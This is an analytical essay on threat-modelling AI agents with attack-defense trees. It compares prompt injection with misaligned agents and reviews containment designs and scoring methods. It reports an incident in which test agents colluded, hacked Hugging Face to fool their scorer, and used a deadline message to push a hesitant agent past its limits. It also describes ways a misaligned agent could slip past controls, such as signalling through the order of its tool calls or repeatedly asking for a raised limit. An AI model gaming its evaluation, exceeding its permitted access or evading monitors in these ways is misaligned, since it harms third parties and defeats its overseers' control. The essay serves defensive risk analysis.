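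An outside investigation gives a more specific motive. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks within hours of finding one another. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

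Neither investigation found that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that the agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it lay outside their tasks, so they weren't simply confused about their limits.

These accounts of motive come from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that drove their behavior. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Without those instructions, readers can't judge how far the wording encouraged the agents to win by any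 means.

### Which branch the incident belongs on

The email tree at the start had three causes: a planted instruction, the agent's own aim, and a plain mistake. No outsider planted anything, and an agent that recognizes an action as out of scope and continues isn't making the same kind of mistake as one that confuses two customers with the same surname. That leaves the agent's own aim, which was to fool the scorer. OpenAI did not want that aim and describes the actions as misaligned.

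The comparison to a disloyal insider is still awkward. People usually picture such an insider as someone who secretly works for something else. These agents were trying to get a high score on a test that their operator had told them to take, and an unwanted aim grew out of the assigned one. An analyst who looked only for hidden loyalties would have missed the unwanted aim.

The branch also depends on who draws the tree. OpenAI's tree would show an insider, since the agents started on OpenAI's machines with access it had given them. Hugging Face's tree would show an outside attacker, since the agents had no legitimate access there and needed entry steps. The cost and skill of those steps have their ordinary meaning. The claim that a misaligned agent needs no entry step therefore applies only to systems its operator has already opened to it.

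Agents' influence on one another makes the classification harder. OpenAI describes an agent that was going to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but recognized that it shouldn't and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. The message worked much like a prompt injection, because text the agent read overrode its operator's limits. But the sender was another of OpenAI's agents, so the first agent was not hijacked in the strict sense, which requires an outsider. It also hadn't decided to continue on its own. A tree with separate branches for hijacking and misalignment would need another for agents that mislead each other.

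Several agents refused to join after reading the message board, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The test is a real case of the two-player problem because some agents performed attack steps, others performed defensive ones, and the agent that paused before the go-ahead did both in turn.

Axios reports that in the weeks after this incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Analysts can no longer treat the branch for an agent's own aim as purely hypothetical, even if they disagree about how to label it.

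### Trees for authorized insiders

Several existing methods change the tree to allow for unusual attackers. The attacker closest to a misaligned agent is the one in Ray and Poolsapassit's *Using Attack Trees to Identify Malicious Attacks from Authorized Insiders* (2005), which describes a way to catch employees who attack a system through operations they have permission to perform. The method starts with a tree of all known attacks on the system and a list of the operations a user's job involves. An algorithm removes every branch that the user couldn't complete with those operations. If nothing remains, the job poses no threat as long as the user keeps to it. Otherwise, the system tracks the user's progress along the remaining branches and warns an administrator when the user gets too far.

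The measure of progress is n/m, where m is the least effort needed to reach the root along the most advanced path and n is the part of that effort already done. Each step takes one unit of effort. In one of Ray and Poolsapassit's examples, the user has completed 3 of 10 units. They call the result, 0.3, the probability of an attack, but it measures how far the user has got, not whether the user intends to continue.

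Suppose the leak requires the email assistant to open a customer's record and address an email to someone outside the company. Each step takes one unit, and combining them under an AND gate adds one unit for each, so m is 4. The assistant completes the first two units whenever it answers a customer, so its score is 2/4, or 0.5, during ordinary work. A warning level below 0.5 would set off alarms all day, and a level above it would leave little time to react.

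Pruning is more useful than the score because it depends on what a job permits rather than on what an attacker has the resources to do, and the operator of an AI agent can determine what the job permits from the agent's list of tools. Pruning also shows which permissions to remove. Ray and Poolsapassit keep a separate tree for each user so that harmless actions by two people aren't mistaken for parts of one attack. If users might collude, they recommend also keeping a tree for the whole system, which would have been the relevant tree in July 2026.

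The method would have struggled with the incident in other ways. It covers known attacks, but the agents used previously unknown flaws. Their assigned job did not include breaking into another company, so the pruned tree might have been empty. Ray and Poolsapassit allow for this by recommending that a separate monitor watch for users who depart from their declared plans. OpenAI had not extended that kind of protection to the tests.

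### Fault trees with attack events

A second method uses the merged fault and attack trees that safety engineers developed. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a drone that might crash into a person because a rotor breaks or because control messages get lost. The messages may get lost by accident or through an "attack event", in which someone floods the drone's communication channel.

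A fault leaf needs only a probability or a rate, not a budget, skill or motive, so an analyst could enter "the agent acts on its own aim" the way an engineer enters "the rotor breaks". *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (2022) lists at least five versions of these combined trees, some of which add random timing.

Pekaric and colleagues leave out attacker profiles, even for the attack events. Experts have to write these profiles by hand, which would defeat the purpose of an automatic tool, and inaccurate profiles can create a false sense of security. Instead, they use a published score that estimates how likely someone is to exploit a known software flaw, though analysts can still add profiles manually. This is encouraging for anyone who can't describe a misaligned agent's motives, because the tool works without them. But the published scores exist because many attackers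 exploit many flaws in public, and nobody publishes a comparable score for agents that turn on their operators.

Treating misalignment as a fault also discards information. The agents in July 2026 divided up the work and tried new routes when old ones failed. A rotor doesn't break more often because someone is relying on it, and it doesn't look for another way to cause a crash after an engineer strengthens it. A fault leaf can represent the probability that such behavior starts, but the steps that follow and the choices between them belong in an attack tree.

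### Trees with several participants

The most ambitious repair keeps the attack steps and records who performs each one. *Hackers vs. Security* (Arias, Budde and colleagues, 2019) turns each node of an attack-defense tree into a small state machine and assigns it to a participant. (The paper calls participants "agents", but they can be people or programs.) Each side can have several participants, who work one after another or at the same time.

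The main example is a museum robbery. The thieves have to bribe a guard, which takes an hour and €500, and force an armored door, which takes two hours and €100. An alarm then goes off, and the police arrive in 10 minutes. Taking the treasure needs 2 minutes. The thieves can leave through the emergency exit, which is free but takes 10 minutes, or by helicopter, which costs €500 and takes 3. The police would catch them if they used the exit, because they would need 12 minutes in total, but the helicopter gets them out in 5. The cheapest robbery that works costs €1,100, whereas an ordinary cost calculation that ignored the police would give €600. A second thief doesn't change the cost but saves an hour, because one can bribe the guard while the other works on the door.

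Such a tree can describe features of AI agents that an ordinary one can't. One participant could be the outsider who writes the message, and another the assistant that obeys it. Copies of an agent could share the work, and the analyst could compare the time they need with a monitor's response time. This comparison was decisive in July 2026. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

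But Arias and colleagues require that no participant handle both attack nodes and defense nodes. This rule excludes the email assistant, which refuses some planted instructions and may obey others, as well as the agent that paused and then went ahead. The attackers also remain a coalition with a shared goal at the root, so adding participants to each side doesn't create a third side.

A follow-up paper, *Minimal Schedule with Minimal Number of Agents in Attack-Defence Trees* (Arias, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021), calculates the smallest team that can complete an attack in the shortest time. It assumes that team size affects how long an attack takes but not whether it is feasible, because one participant could do everything in sequence. The July incident calls this assumption into question. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some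 ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. A lone agent that sacrifices its own task has nobody to pass the result to. For teams of AI agents, the number of participants can therefore determine whether an attack is feasible.

### New leaf values and new nodes

Supporters of a single tree can accept most of these criticisms and still keep the tree. Analysts usually assign values only to the attacker's actions, but Copae and colleagues extended the method by giving the defender's actions their own values and calculating results for both players side by side. Similarly, an analyst could keep separate values for the outsider and the agent instead of putting both on one scale.

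The usual descriptions of an attacker also have rough equivalents for a misaligned agent.

| Trait | For an outsider | For a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What the attacker must obtain | What the operator has permitted |
| Cost | The attacker's money and time | The computing budget the operator allows |
| Skill | The attacker's training and tools | The model's measured ability at each step |
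| Motive | What the attacker stands to gain | Conditions that set off unwanted behavior, such as an unsolvable task |

Of these, the operator can directly change the permissions, the budget and many of the conditions, which is more than a company can usually do about a criminal gang. The July incident supports including the budget, because OpenAI found that agents with very large reasoning budgets were mainly responsible. Even when the agent loses nothing by trying, each attempt uses reasoning that the operator can limit.

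An analyst can model the agent's motive as a small subtree. Suppose the email assistant earns credit for every case it closes, and one customer's parcel is permanently lost. To close the case, the assistant sends the customer's full record to an outside tracing service, although its instructions forbid this. The earlier calculation gave the assistant a 0.005 probability of trying to leak records unprompted in a quarter. If such cases are the only way this happens, the analyst can split that leaf into two. Again with invented numbers, an unsolvable case arises with probability 0.1, and the assistant responds by sending out the record with probability 0.05. The AND rule gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, as before.

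With this division, the analyst can add a defense that would have had no place on a single leaf labeled "misaligned agent." The company could let the assistant close a case as unresolved without losing credit. If this prevents the behavior half the time, the probability of the misaligned branch falls to 0.25 percent, and the total risk of a leak falls from about 2.0 percent to 1.8 percent. OpenAI is pursuing a similar remedy by training models to report broken tasks and stop safely.

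The constraint on changing sides needs a new kind of node. One solution is to treat the assistant as two participants, a loyal one that performs defenses and a disloyal one that performs attack steps, and add a node for the switch between them. The gates that Arias and colleagues use for steps in a fixed order could make the switch come before the attack. This would handle an assistant that changes sides once, but if the assistant hesitates, receives encouraging messages and continues, the tree would need a node for each change.

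These additions answer the objection when the analyst wants the probability of a leak. But they don't give the outsider and the assistant a common aim, so the analyst still has to calculate each one's cheapest or best option separately. The analyst also needs a probability that the assistant switches from loyal to disloyal, and can't get it from the record of an assistant that has never misbehaved.

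## The case for assuming the agent is compromised and estimating nothing

Advocates of worst-case design argue that nobody needs the missing probability. A company can't rule out that a planted instruction will take over its email assistant, and it can't verify the assistant's goals, but it does control which records the assistant can open and where the assistant can send them. The company should therefore assume that the assistant will do the worst its access allows, and reduce that access until the company can tolerate the result.

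### Why access is easier to judge than aims

AI companies support both premises. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that nobody can trace a model's behavior to particular training data or internal settings the way engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code. He wants models to write out their reasoning in readable form but doesn't consider that text dependable. If a company uses a second model to check the first, it may only end up with two systems it can't inspect.

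Nadella advises treating every model as an insider risk: "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start." This applies even to a model without malice, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. The controls have to sit outside the model, following a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, gave a reason closer to misalignment. *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses* (Firoz, 2026) quotes Gallot as saying that frontier models "cannot be trusted" because training them to get results often leads to reward hacking. Reward hacking is also OpenAI's main explanation for the July 2026 incident.

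OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise calls for controls that still work when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". It defines an agent's "blast radius" as the harm still possible with the controls in place, and its "maximum completed effect" as the most serious thing it can finish before someone else has to make a decision. An analyst can work out both from the agent's permissions and the controls on them, without a theory of why it would misbehave. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies that a person must approve. The approval limits what the agent can send in a reply, but the agent has already read the cases and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

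Most designs built on this idea were meant to stop prompt injection. Whether they can also contain a misaligned agent depends on which parts of the system their designers assumed were honest.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule concerns three properties of an agent:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

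An agent may have at most two of these in a session. A session begins with an empty context window, which is the text the model can see while it works. If a task requires all three in the same session, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check.

A planted instruction can make an email assistant forward private messages only if the assistant has all three properties, so removing any one of them stops the attack. In Meta's example, a developer could limit the assistant to reading mail from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

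A misaligned agent doesn't need the untrustworthy input. If the company removes only that property, the agent still has the private data and a way to send it out. Cutting off either the data or outside communication prevents a leak whatever the agent's aim. In another of Meta's examples, a coding agent can change a company's production systems, and the safeguard is to filter what the agent reads by who wrote it, so that human reviewers rarely have to step in. That filter doesn't stop a model that has its own reasons for damaging those systems.

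The customer-service assistant has to read mail from strangers and look up customer records, so the company can restrict only what it sends. Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change partway through a session. For example, the agent can browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate outside before it opens internal systems. This order should contain a misaligned agent too, provided the agent can't save what it reads for a later session in which it can communicate outside.

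Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats that the rule doesn't sufficiently cover, and it warns that a user may blindly approve a request. The Frontier Model Forum similarly worries that some forms of human approval create only "the illusion of oversight".

### Separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes a different approach with CaMeL, a system that lets the agent read untrusted material but keeps that material away from the part that decides what to do. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) describe one model that writes a plan from the user's request and a second, quarantined model that handles the untrusted content. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs it tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against the company's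 policies.

Suppose the operator asks the email assistant to answer questions about deliveries. The planner writes a program that opens each message, has the quarantined model extract the order number, looks up the order and sends its status to the customer. A paragraph planted in a message might cause the quarantined model to return another customer's order number, but it can't add a step to the program that mails records to a new address. A policy can stop the reply if the person who wrote the message isn't entitled to see that order.

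The guarantee depends on an honest planner. A misaligned planner could write the leak into the program itself. The stranger's address would then come from a trusted part of the system, so a check on its origin would find nothing wrong. The separation would not stop this leak, and the company could rely only on a policy on who may receive customer records. Misalignment in the quarantined model would add less risk, because the design already allows for an outsider controlling that model's answers.

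Separation might also make misbehavior less likely to start, though it doesn't rule it out. For example, a planner that never reads the mail won't see messages about a plan to replace it.

Tallam and Miller point out that information can also leak indirectly. For example, a program might use a loop to fetch a web page n times, where n is a secret number. Anyone who can see the page's access log can learn n by counting the requests. A planted instruction is unlikely to add such a loop because it can't rewrite the program, but a misaligned planner could include one from the start.

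A later version, multi-CaMeL, covers agents that work together. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), it sends trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels, so that the data doesn't reach the next planner as an instruction. That should keep planted text from spreading between agents. It would not necessarily have stopped the go-ahead message in July 2026, because that message came from another of the operator's own agents, and separating the channels doesn't protect against a sender that can use the instruction channel.

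### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. Data derived from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both, and the summary is untrusted if either document is.

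The system applies two checks before the agent uses a tool:

- **Trust check:** The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it.
- **Reader check:** The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. If S is the set of permitted readers and R is the set of recipients, R must be a subset of S.

The trust check would stop the assistant from sending mail after it reads a stranger's email, because that email is untrusted. This blocks the planted instruction but also keeps the assistant from doing its job. Costa and colleagues therefore built FIDES, a planner that stores untrusted text under a name and can pass it to a tool without reading it. When the planner needs to know something about the text, an isolated model can answer in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer to "Does this message ask for a meeting?"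 gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over what happens next.

They tested these designs on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions. An ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attacks. With the checks in place, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any. The table shows the percentage of legitimate tasks each completed without an attack.

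| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent lost half its usefulness when security was enforced, and FIDES recovered only part of that loss. These results are for GPT-4o, an old model, and better models lose less. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o. But some of the loss is inherent in the design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust check is supposed to prevent.

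Costa and colleagues assume the language model can be trusted, but the reader check doesn't need that assumption. It uses only the data's label and the list of recipients, and the system labels everything the model writes according to everything the model has read. So a misaligned assistant couldn't remove the restriction on a customer's record by paraphrasing it or putting it in code, and couldn't email the record to anyone outside the list of permitted readers.

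The trust check offers much less protection, because a misaligned model that has seen only trusted material passes it every time. Costa and colleagues note that with the trust check alone, confidential data can leave only when nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, so the release "can be assumed to be intentional". But if the model is misaligned, the intention may be the model's rather than the user's.

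Even the reader check has a gap, because it controls the data that the agent puts into a tool call but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret. A misaligned assistant could exploit it on purpose, for instance by agreeing in advance that one harmless action means "yes" and another means "no". It could leak a short password quickly this way, though a customer database would take much longer.

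An agent with a command line has many more ways to move data. *Flowsh* (2026) extends the labels to commands by tracking what each command reads from files and the network. It holds back file changes and network requests until it has checked them, and sends violations to the agent's normal approval process. File labels last across sessions, so an agent that saved a record today would still face the restriction if it tried to send it tomorrow.

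### The worst case as a tree calculation

Worst-case design amounts to a particular way of filling in an attack-defense tree. The formula for the email leak was ((M AND O) OR U) AND C, where M is a planted message, O is the agent's obedience, U is an unprompted attempt and C is an open channel. The estimates for these were 0.5, 0.04, 0.005 and 0.8, which gave a 2.0 percent chance of a leak each quarter.

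An analyst who assumes the worst about the agent sets both behavior leaves, O and U, to 1:

1. The hijacking branch becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
2. The OR gate gives 0.5 + 1 − (0.5 × 1) = 1.
3. The final AND gate gives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

The result, 80 percent, is the value of the open channel. It is the probability of a leak if the assistant is certain to try, not a forecast of the company's chance of a leak this quarter.

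Setting U to 1 would have been enough, since the OR gate then gives 1 regardless of the hijacking branch. Many defenses against injection make the milder assumption that the agent obeys every planted message but never acts on its own aim. With O at 1 and U at 0, the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A perfect rule about trusted senders reduces this to zero, but it leaves the risk at 0.8 if U is 1. Only closing the channel works under both assumptions, which is why the Rule of Two protects against a misaligned agent in some arrangements but not others.

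The value 0.8 is itself an estimate. An assistant determined to leak the records could wait until the channel is open, so a consistent pessimist would set C to 0 if a defense closes the channel and to 1 otherwise. The calculation then contains only ones and zeros, and its result is yes or no.

Assuming the agent is compromised still requires a good tree, because any channel the analyst forgets is treated as closed. In the booking-service tree by Van hamme and colleagues, the image links would have been easy to miss. Entering 0 for a closed channel also assumes that the barrier holds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

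### What an analyst loses without estimates

Suppose the assistant can send data out by email and through image links, and the company has time to close only one of these channels this month. In the yes-or-no calculation, a leak remains possible whichever channel the company closes. Closing either one therefore appears useless, and the calculation gives the company no basis for choosing which to close first.

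Estimates of how likely each channel is to be usable for a leak would show which to close first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability is 0.75 for email and 0.2 for image links, and that the two are independent. The probability that at least one is usable is then 0.75 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.8, as before. Closing email reduces it to 0.2, while closing the links reduces it only to 0.75, so email should be closed first. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the agent's behavior, which suggests that a reasonable compromise is to assume the worst about the agent but still estimate probabilities for the system around it.

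Supporters of the strict version can reply that the company should rank access by the harm it permits. OpenAI's blast radius is useful for this, and the company would use it to decide to protect payment details before delivery dates. But blast radius can't distinguish between two routes to the same records.

A harder problem is how much usefulness to give up. Switching the assistant off is the surest way to reduce the worst case, and the calculation doesn't count the usefulness lost. Suppose a leak would cost the company €200,000, and having staff approve every outgoing email would cost €30,000 a quarter and stop every leak. The approvals aren't worth the money at the estimated risk of 2.0 percent, where the expected loss is about €4,000 a quarter, but they seem well worth it at the worst-case value of 0.8, where the expected loss is €160,000.

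The company can choose between these answers without a precise estimate. The approvals pay for themselves if the probability of a leak is above 30,000 / 200,000, or 15 percent. Since the channel is open with probability 0.8, the probability that the assistant attempts a leak, for whatever reason, would have to be above about 19 percent a quarter. Someone who can't say whether the true figure is 0.5 percent or 3 percent can still be fairly confident that it is below 19 percent. Refusing to estimate avoids false precision, but it also means ignoring this knowledge.

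Refusing to estimate likelihoods also makes it impossible to call a risk small enough to accept. An obscure channel that might reveal one bit a day counts as open, just like unrestricted email. In practice, designers make exceptions by estimating likelihoods informally. For example, Costa and colleagues sensibly allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email to influence the agent because such an answer is unlikely to carry an injection.

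Microsoft openly brings estimates back in its products. Nine days after Nadella's essay, Nadim Abdo presented the company's new controls for agents in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026). Riley (2026) reports in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* that each agent gets a continuously updated risk score, which rises when the agent's behavior departs from what its user or organization intended. As the score rises, the system might first limit the agent to read-only access. It can then hold the agent's more serious actions for human approval, and finally isolate or stop the agent.

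This gives companies the order of restrictions that a pure worst-case rule lacks, and it lets agents that behave well stay more useful. But a score based on behavior changes only after something looks wrong, and the email assistant can leak a record in one message. For that first message, the company has to rely on limits that apply whatever the score. Riley describes some of these limits too. An agent receives only the access its current task requires, and never more authority than the person it works for.

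## Do trees rank defenses the same way for both threats?

A company protecting its email assistant can rarely pay for every defense at once, so it has to decide which to add first. Some defenses work against both threats and others against only one. With a tree that includes both threats, the company can rank all the defenses by how much each lowers the probability of a leak. It can also check how much the ranking depends on the estimate for the misaligned agent.

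### Three defenses for the email assistant

Suppose the company is considering three defenses, again with invented numbers:

- **A recipient list** allows outgoing mail only to approved addresses. It closes the email route but not the image links, so the probability that a channel is open falls from 0.8 to 0.2.
- **An injection filter** removes three out of four planted messages before the assistant reads them. The probability of a hijack falls from 0.02 to 0.005.
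- **Conduct training** by the model's developer makes the assistant less likely to act on aims of its own. The probability that it tries to leak records unprompted falls by four fifths, from 0.005 to 0.001.

If H is the probability of a hijack, U the probability of an unprompted attempt and C the probability of an open channel, the probability of a leak is (H + U − HU) × C. Without new defenses this gives the familiar 2.0 percent a quarter. The three defenses change it as follows:

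1. With the recipient list, (0.02 + 0.005 − 0.0001) × 0.2 = 0.00498, or 0.50 percent.
2. With the injection filter, (0.005 + 0.005 − 0.000025) × 0.8 = 0.00798, or 0.80 percent.
3. With conduct training, (0.02 + 0.001 − 0.00002) × 0.8 = 0.0168, or 1.7 percent.

The estimate for the misaligned agent is the least certain number here, so the company should repeat the calculation with a much higher value. In the right-hand column of the table, U is 0.05, ten times the first estimate. Training still removes four fifths of the attempts and leaves 0.01.

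| Defense added | Leak probability if U is 0.005 | Leak probability if U is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Recipient list | 0.50% | 1.4% |
| Injection filter | 0.80% | 4.4% |
| Conduct training | 1.7% | 2.4% |

The recipient list ranks first in both columns, while the filter and the training swap places. The list removes three quarters of the total risk, regardless of how that risk is split between the threats. The filter removes three quarters of only the hijacking risk, which makes up most of the total in the left column but less than a third in the right.

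The other two defenses swap ranks when U is about 1.9 percent a quarter. The filter lowers the probability of a hijack by 0.015, and the training lowers the probability of an unprompted attempt by 0.8 × U, so the reductions are equal when U is 0.015 / 0.8. A company that can't tell whether U is 0.1 percent or 1 percent can still choose the filter over the training, because both values are below the crossover.

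### When the shared defense loses first place

The recipient list comes first partly because it works against both threats, but the order also depends on how well each defense works. At the lower estimate, hijacking supplies about 80 percent of the risk, so a filter that stopped more than about 94 percent of hijacks would beat the list. A perfect filter would leave a risk of only 0.4 percent. Conduct training could also beat the list, but only if the assistant had more than a 30 percent chance of trying to leak records each quarter.

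*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well limits of this kind work against injection. Its monitor checks each of an agent's tool calls against limits for the current task. Some limits, such as who may receive an email or how much money the agent may spend, come from the user's request. Others, such as which tools the agent normally uses and how many calls it makes, come from records of similar tasks. The monitor reduced the attack success rate from 38.7 to 16.5 percent on the hardest of four test collections, and to 1.4 percent or less on the other three.

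On the hardest collection, the reduction is about 57 percent. If the recipient list did only that well, it would leave a leak probability of 0.85 percent at the lower estimate, and the injection filter would do slightly better. The comparison is rough because the collection covers many harms besides leaks, but it shows that a middling shared defense can rank below a good defense against the more common threat.

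*RATION* also shows that some parts of a product can work against both threats while others don't. In an example by Du and colleagues, a user asks an agent to process a request for a price quote and send an acknowledgement to one person. The request contains planted instructions to email the quote to an outside auditor. The monitor blocks that email because the user didn't name the auditor, and it would block the same email from a misaligned agent.

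The limits on the number of calls work differently. When an agent exceeds one, the monitor holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider and then raises the limit by half. In the example, the hijacked agent drops the planted errand and finishes the user's task. A misaligned agent that wanted to continue could ask again, and after three interventions its limit would be more than three times the original. Du and colleagues designed the monitor for injection and assume that the danger comes from outside content, so this isn't a flaw in their work. But an analyst building a joint tree should enter the two kinds of limit as separate defenses.

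*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives a more optimistic view of shared defenses. It recommends studying how an attacker could direct an AI system against the computers that host it, and says the "vast majority" of this work would also help if the system attacked without direction. That is plausible for limits on access, though the agenda presents it as a judgment, without measurements.

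### The booking assistant and the missing threat source

The booking-service study by Van hamme and colleagues published scores that can be compared with the invented ranking. In that study, a recipient list and a link filter reduced the risk of customer data theft, and read-only database access reduced the risk of mistaken cancellations.

A third scenario shows that the best defense also depends on the harm at the root. The developer asks the agent to research a topic, and a web page contains a planted instruction to run an enormous database query. The query uses up the database's capacity and takes the booking platform down for every customer. This scenario scored 9, and limits on the time and cost of each query reduced it to 3. A recipient list wouldn't help because no data leaves the company. The sandbox doesn't help with the query or the cancellations because the agent needs the database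 to do its job. An analyst can therefore compare the two threats only when their trees have the same harm at the root.

Van hamme and colleagues give each attack step two ratings of low, moderate or high. One compares the attacker's capability with the skill the step requires. The other estimates how likely the step is to succeed against the existing defenses. A lookup table combines the two ratings into a likelihood. A second table combines the likelihood of the whole scenario with the damage to give a risk from 1 to 9. An accident has no capability to rate, so its steps instead receive an inherent likelihood, which caps the result.

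A misaligned agent fits neither of the method's two kinds of threat source, adversarial and accidental. The adversarial sources, which Van hamme and colleagues adapted from a NIST guide, include human insiders, competitors and states, each with a capability, an intent and a target. The accidental sources are user errors and failures of automated processes. A misaligned agent has an aim, so its actions aren't accidents. But the method keeps an adversary only if it has a credible motive, and few companies could show that their assistant has one. The method might therefore exclude the misaligned agent before anyone draws a tree.

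An analyst could force the agent into either category, but the lookup tables then give very different risks for the theft of customer data. If the analyst treats the agent as a highly capable adversary that is likely to try, the risk starts at 9. The recipient list and the link filter make success unlikely, but the table rates an unlikely step by a highly capable adversary as moderate, so the risk falls only to 6. If the analyst treats the agent as an accident with a low inherent likelihood, the risk starts at 3 and stays there.

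| Source of the theft | Risk before the list and link filter | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer (published scores) | 9 | 3 |
| Misaligned agent entered as a capable adversary | 9 | 6 |
| Misaligned agent entered as a rare accident | 3 | 3 |

The same two defenses lower the score by six points, three points or none, depending on which category the analyst chooses before seeing any evidence about the agent. They appear worthless in the last row, although they would block the same emails and links.

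### The medical assistant and the value of human approval

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) scores attack-defense trees for a medical assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can look up health records. The trees cover three harms: interference with medical procedures, leaks of health records, and loss of access to the records.

For the leaves they used CVSS, the standard system for rating flaws in software. They matched each attack step to a known flaw of a similar kind and took over its exploitability score, which measures how easy an attack is:

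exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors measure how close the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR), and whether a user has to do something (UI). An attack that works over the internet, is simple, and needs neither privileges nor a user's help scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the maximum.

In the tree for interference with medical procedures, a prompt injection has two stages. The attacker first gets access to the channel that carries prompts to the model, through any of five entry points, such as a stolen password or an infected computer, and then injects the malicious prompt. The first stage gets the score of its easiest entry point, and the whole path gets the score of its harder stage.

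| Defenses | Getting access | Injecting the prompt | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| One entry point hardened | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Guardrails on prompts | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| All entry points hardened | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| All entry points hardened and human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Hardening one entry point achieves little because the attacker can use the next easiest. Guardrails, which clean up prompts and separate instructions from data, help more and take less effort. Hardening all five entry points works best. It also lowers the second column because, in the model, an injection counts as more complex once most entry points are complex. Once all five are hardened, adding human approval of important actions changes nothing, although it has the highest cost level on Nagaraja and Bahsi's scale.

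This ranking would be quite different for a misaligned agent, which needs neither a stolen password nor a malicious prompt. Suppose an analyst gives it a path with a single step, "the agent takes a harmful action", and the top score of 3.89. Hardened entry points and prompt guardrails would not change that score. Human approval, which added nothing against injection, is the only defense in the table that would work here. It would reduce the score to 2.84, because a person would have to do something before the action went through.

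The scoring system also fits insiders poorly. An attack that requires privileges gets a lower score because most attackers don't have them. One of the five entry points, a malicious user who is authorized to use the assistant, scores 2.84, while an infected computer scores 3.89. If an analyst scored a misaligned agent the same way, its access would make it look less dangerous.

Even for injection, the ranking doesn't carry over directly to the email assistant. In the medical tree, an attacker who poisons a source the assistant reads still has to get through one of the five entry points, whereas a stranger can write to a customer service address without stealing or infecting anything. Guardrails and limits on actions would therefore matter more for the email assistant than the table indicates.

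Another branch of the same tree supports limits on actions. It covers attacks on the software that assigns tasks to the assistant's tools, and it also starts at 3.89. Limiting which tasks may run and in what order, and checking the data and responses that pass between components, lower that to 1.62 without hardening the entry points. A limit on which tasks may run would also restrict a misaligned agent, as long as the agent can't change the limit.

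### Layers that the minimum rule leaves out

Human approval did not change the score in the medical tree because of the rule for combining steps that must all succeed. Nagaraja and Bahsi take the minimum of the steps' scores, as do Van hamme and colleagues, so the hardest step alone determines the result. Once one step is hard, making another equally hard has no effect.

A second layer does have an effect when the tree uses probabilities. If an attacker succeeds at each of two independent stages one time in ten, they get through both one time in a hundred, but the minimum of the two probabilities is still one in ten.

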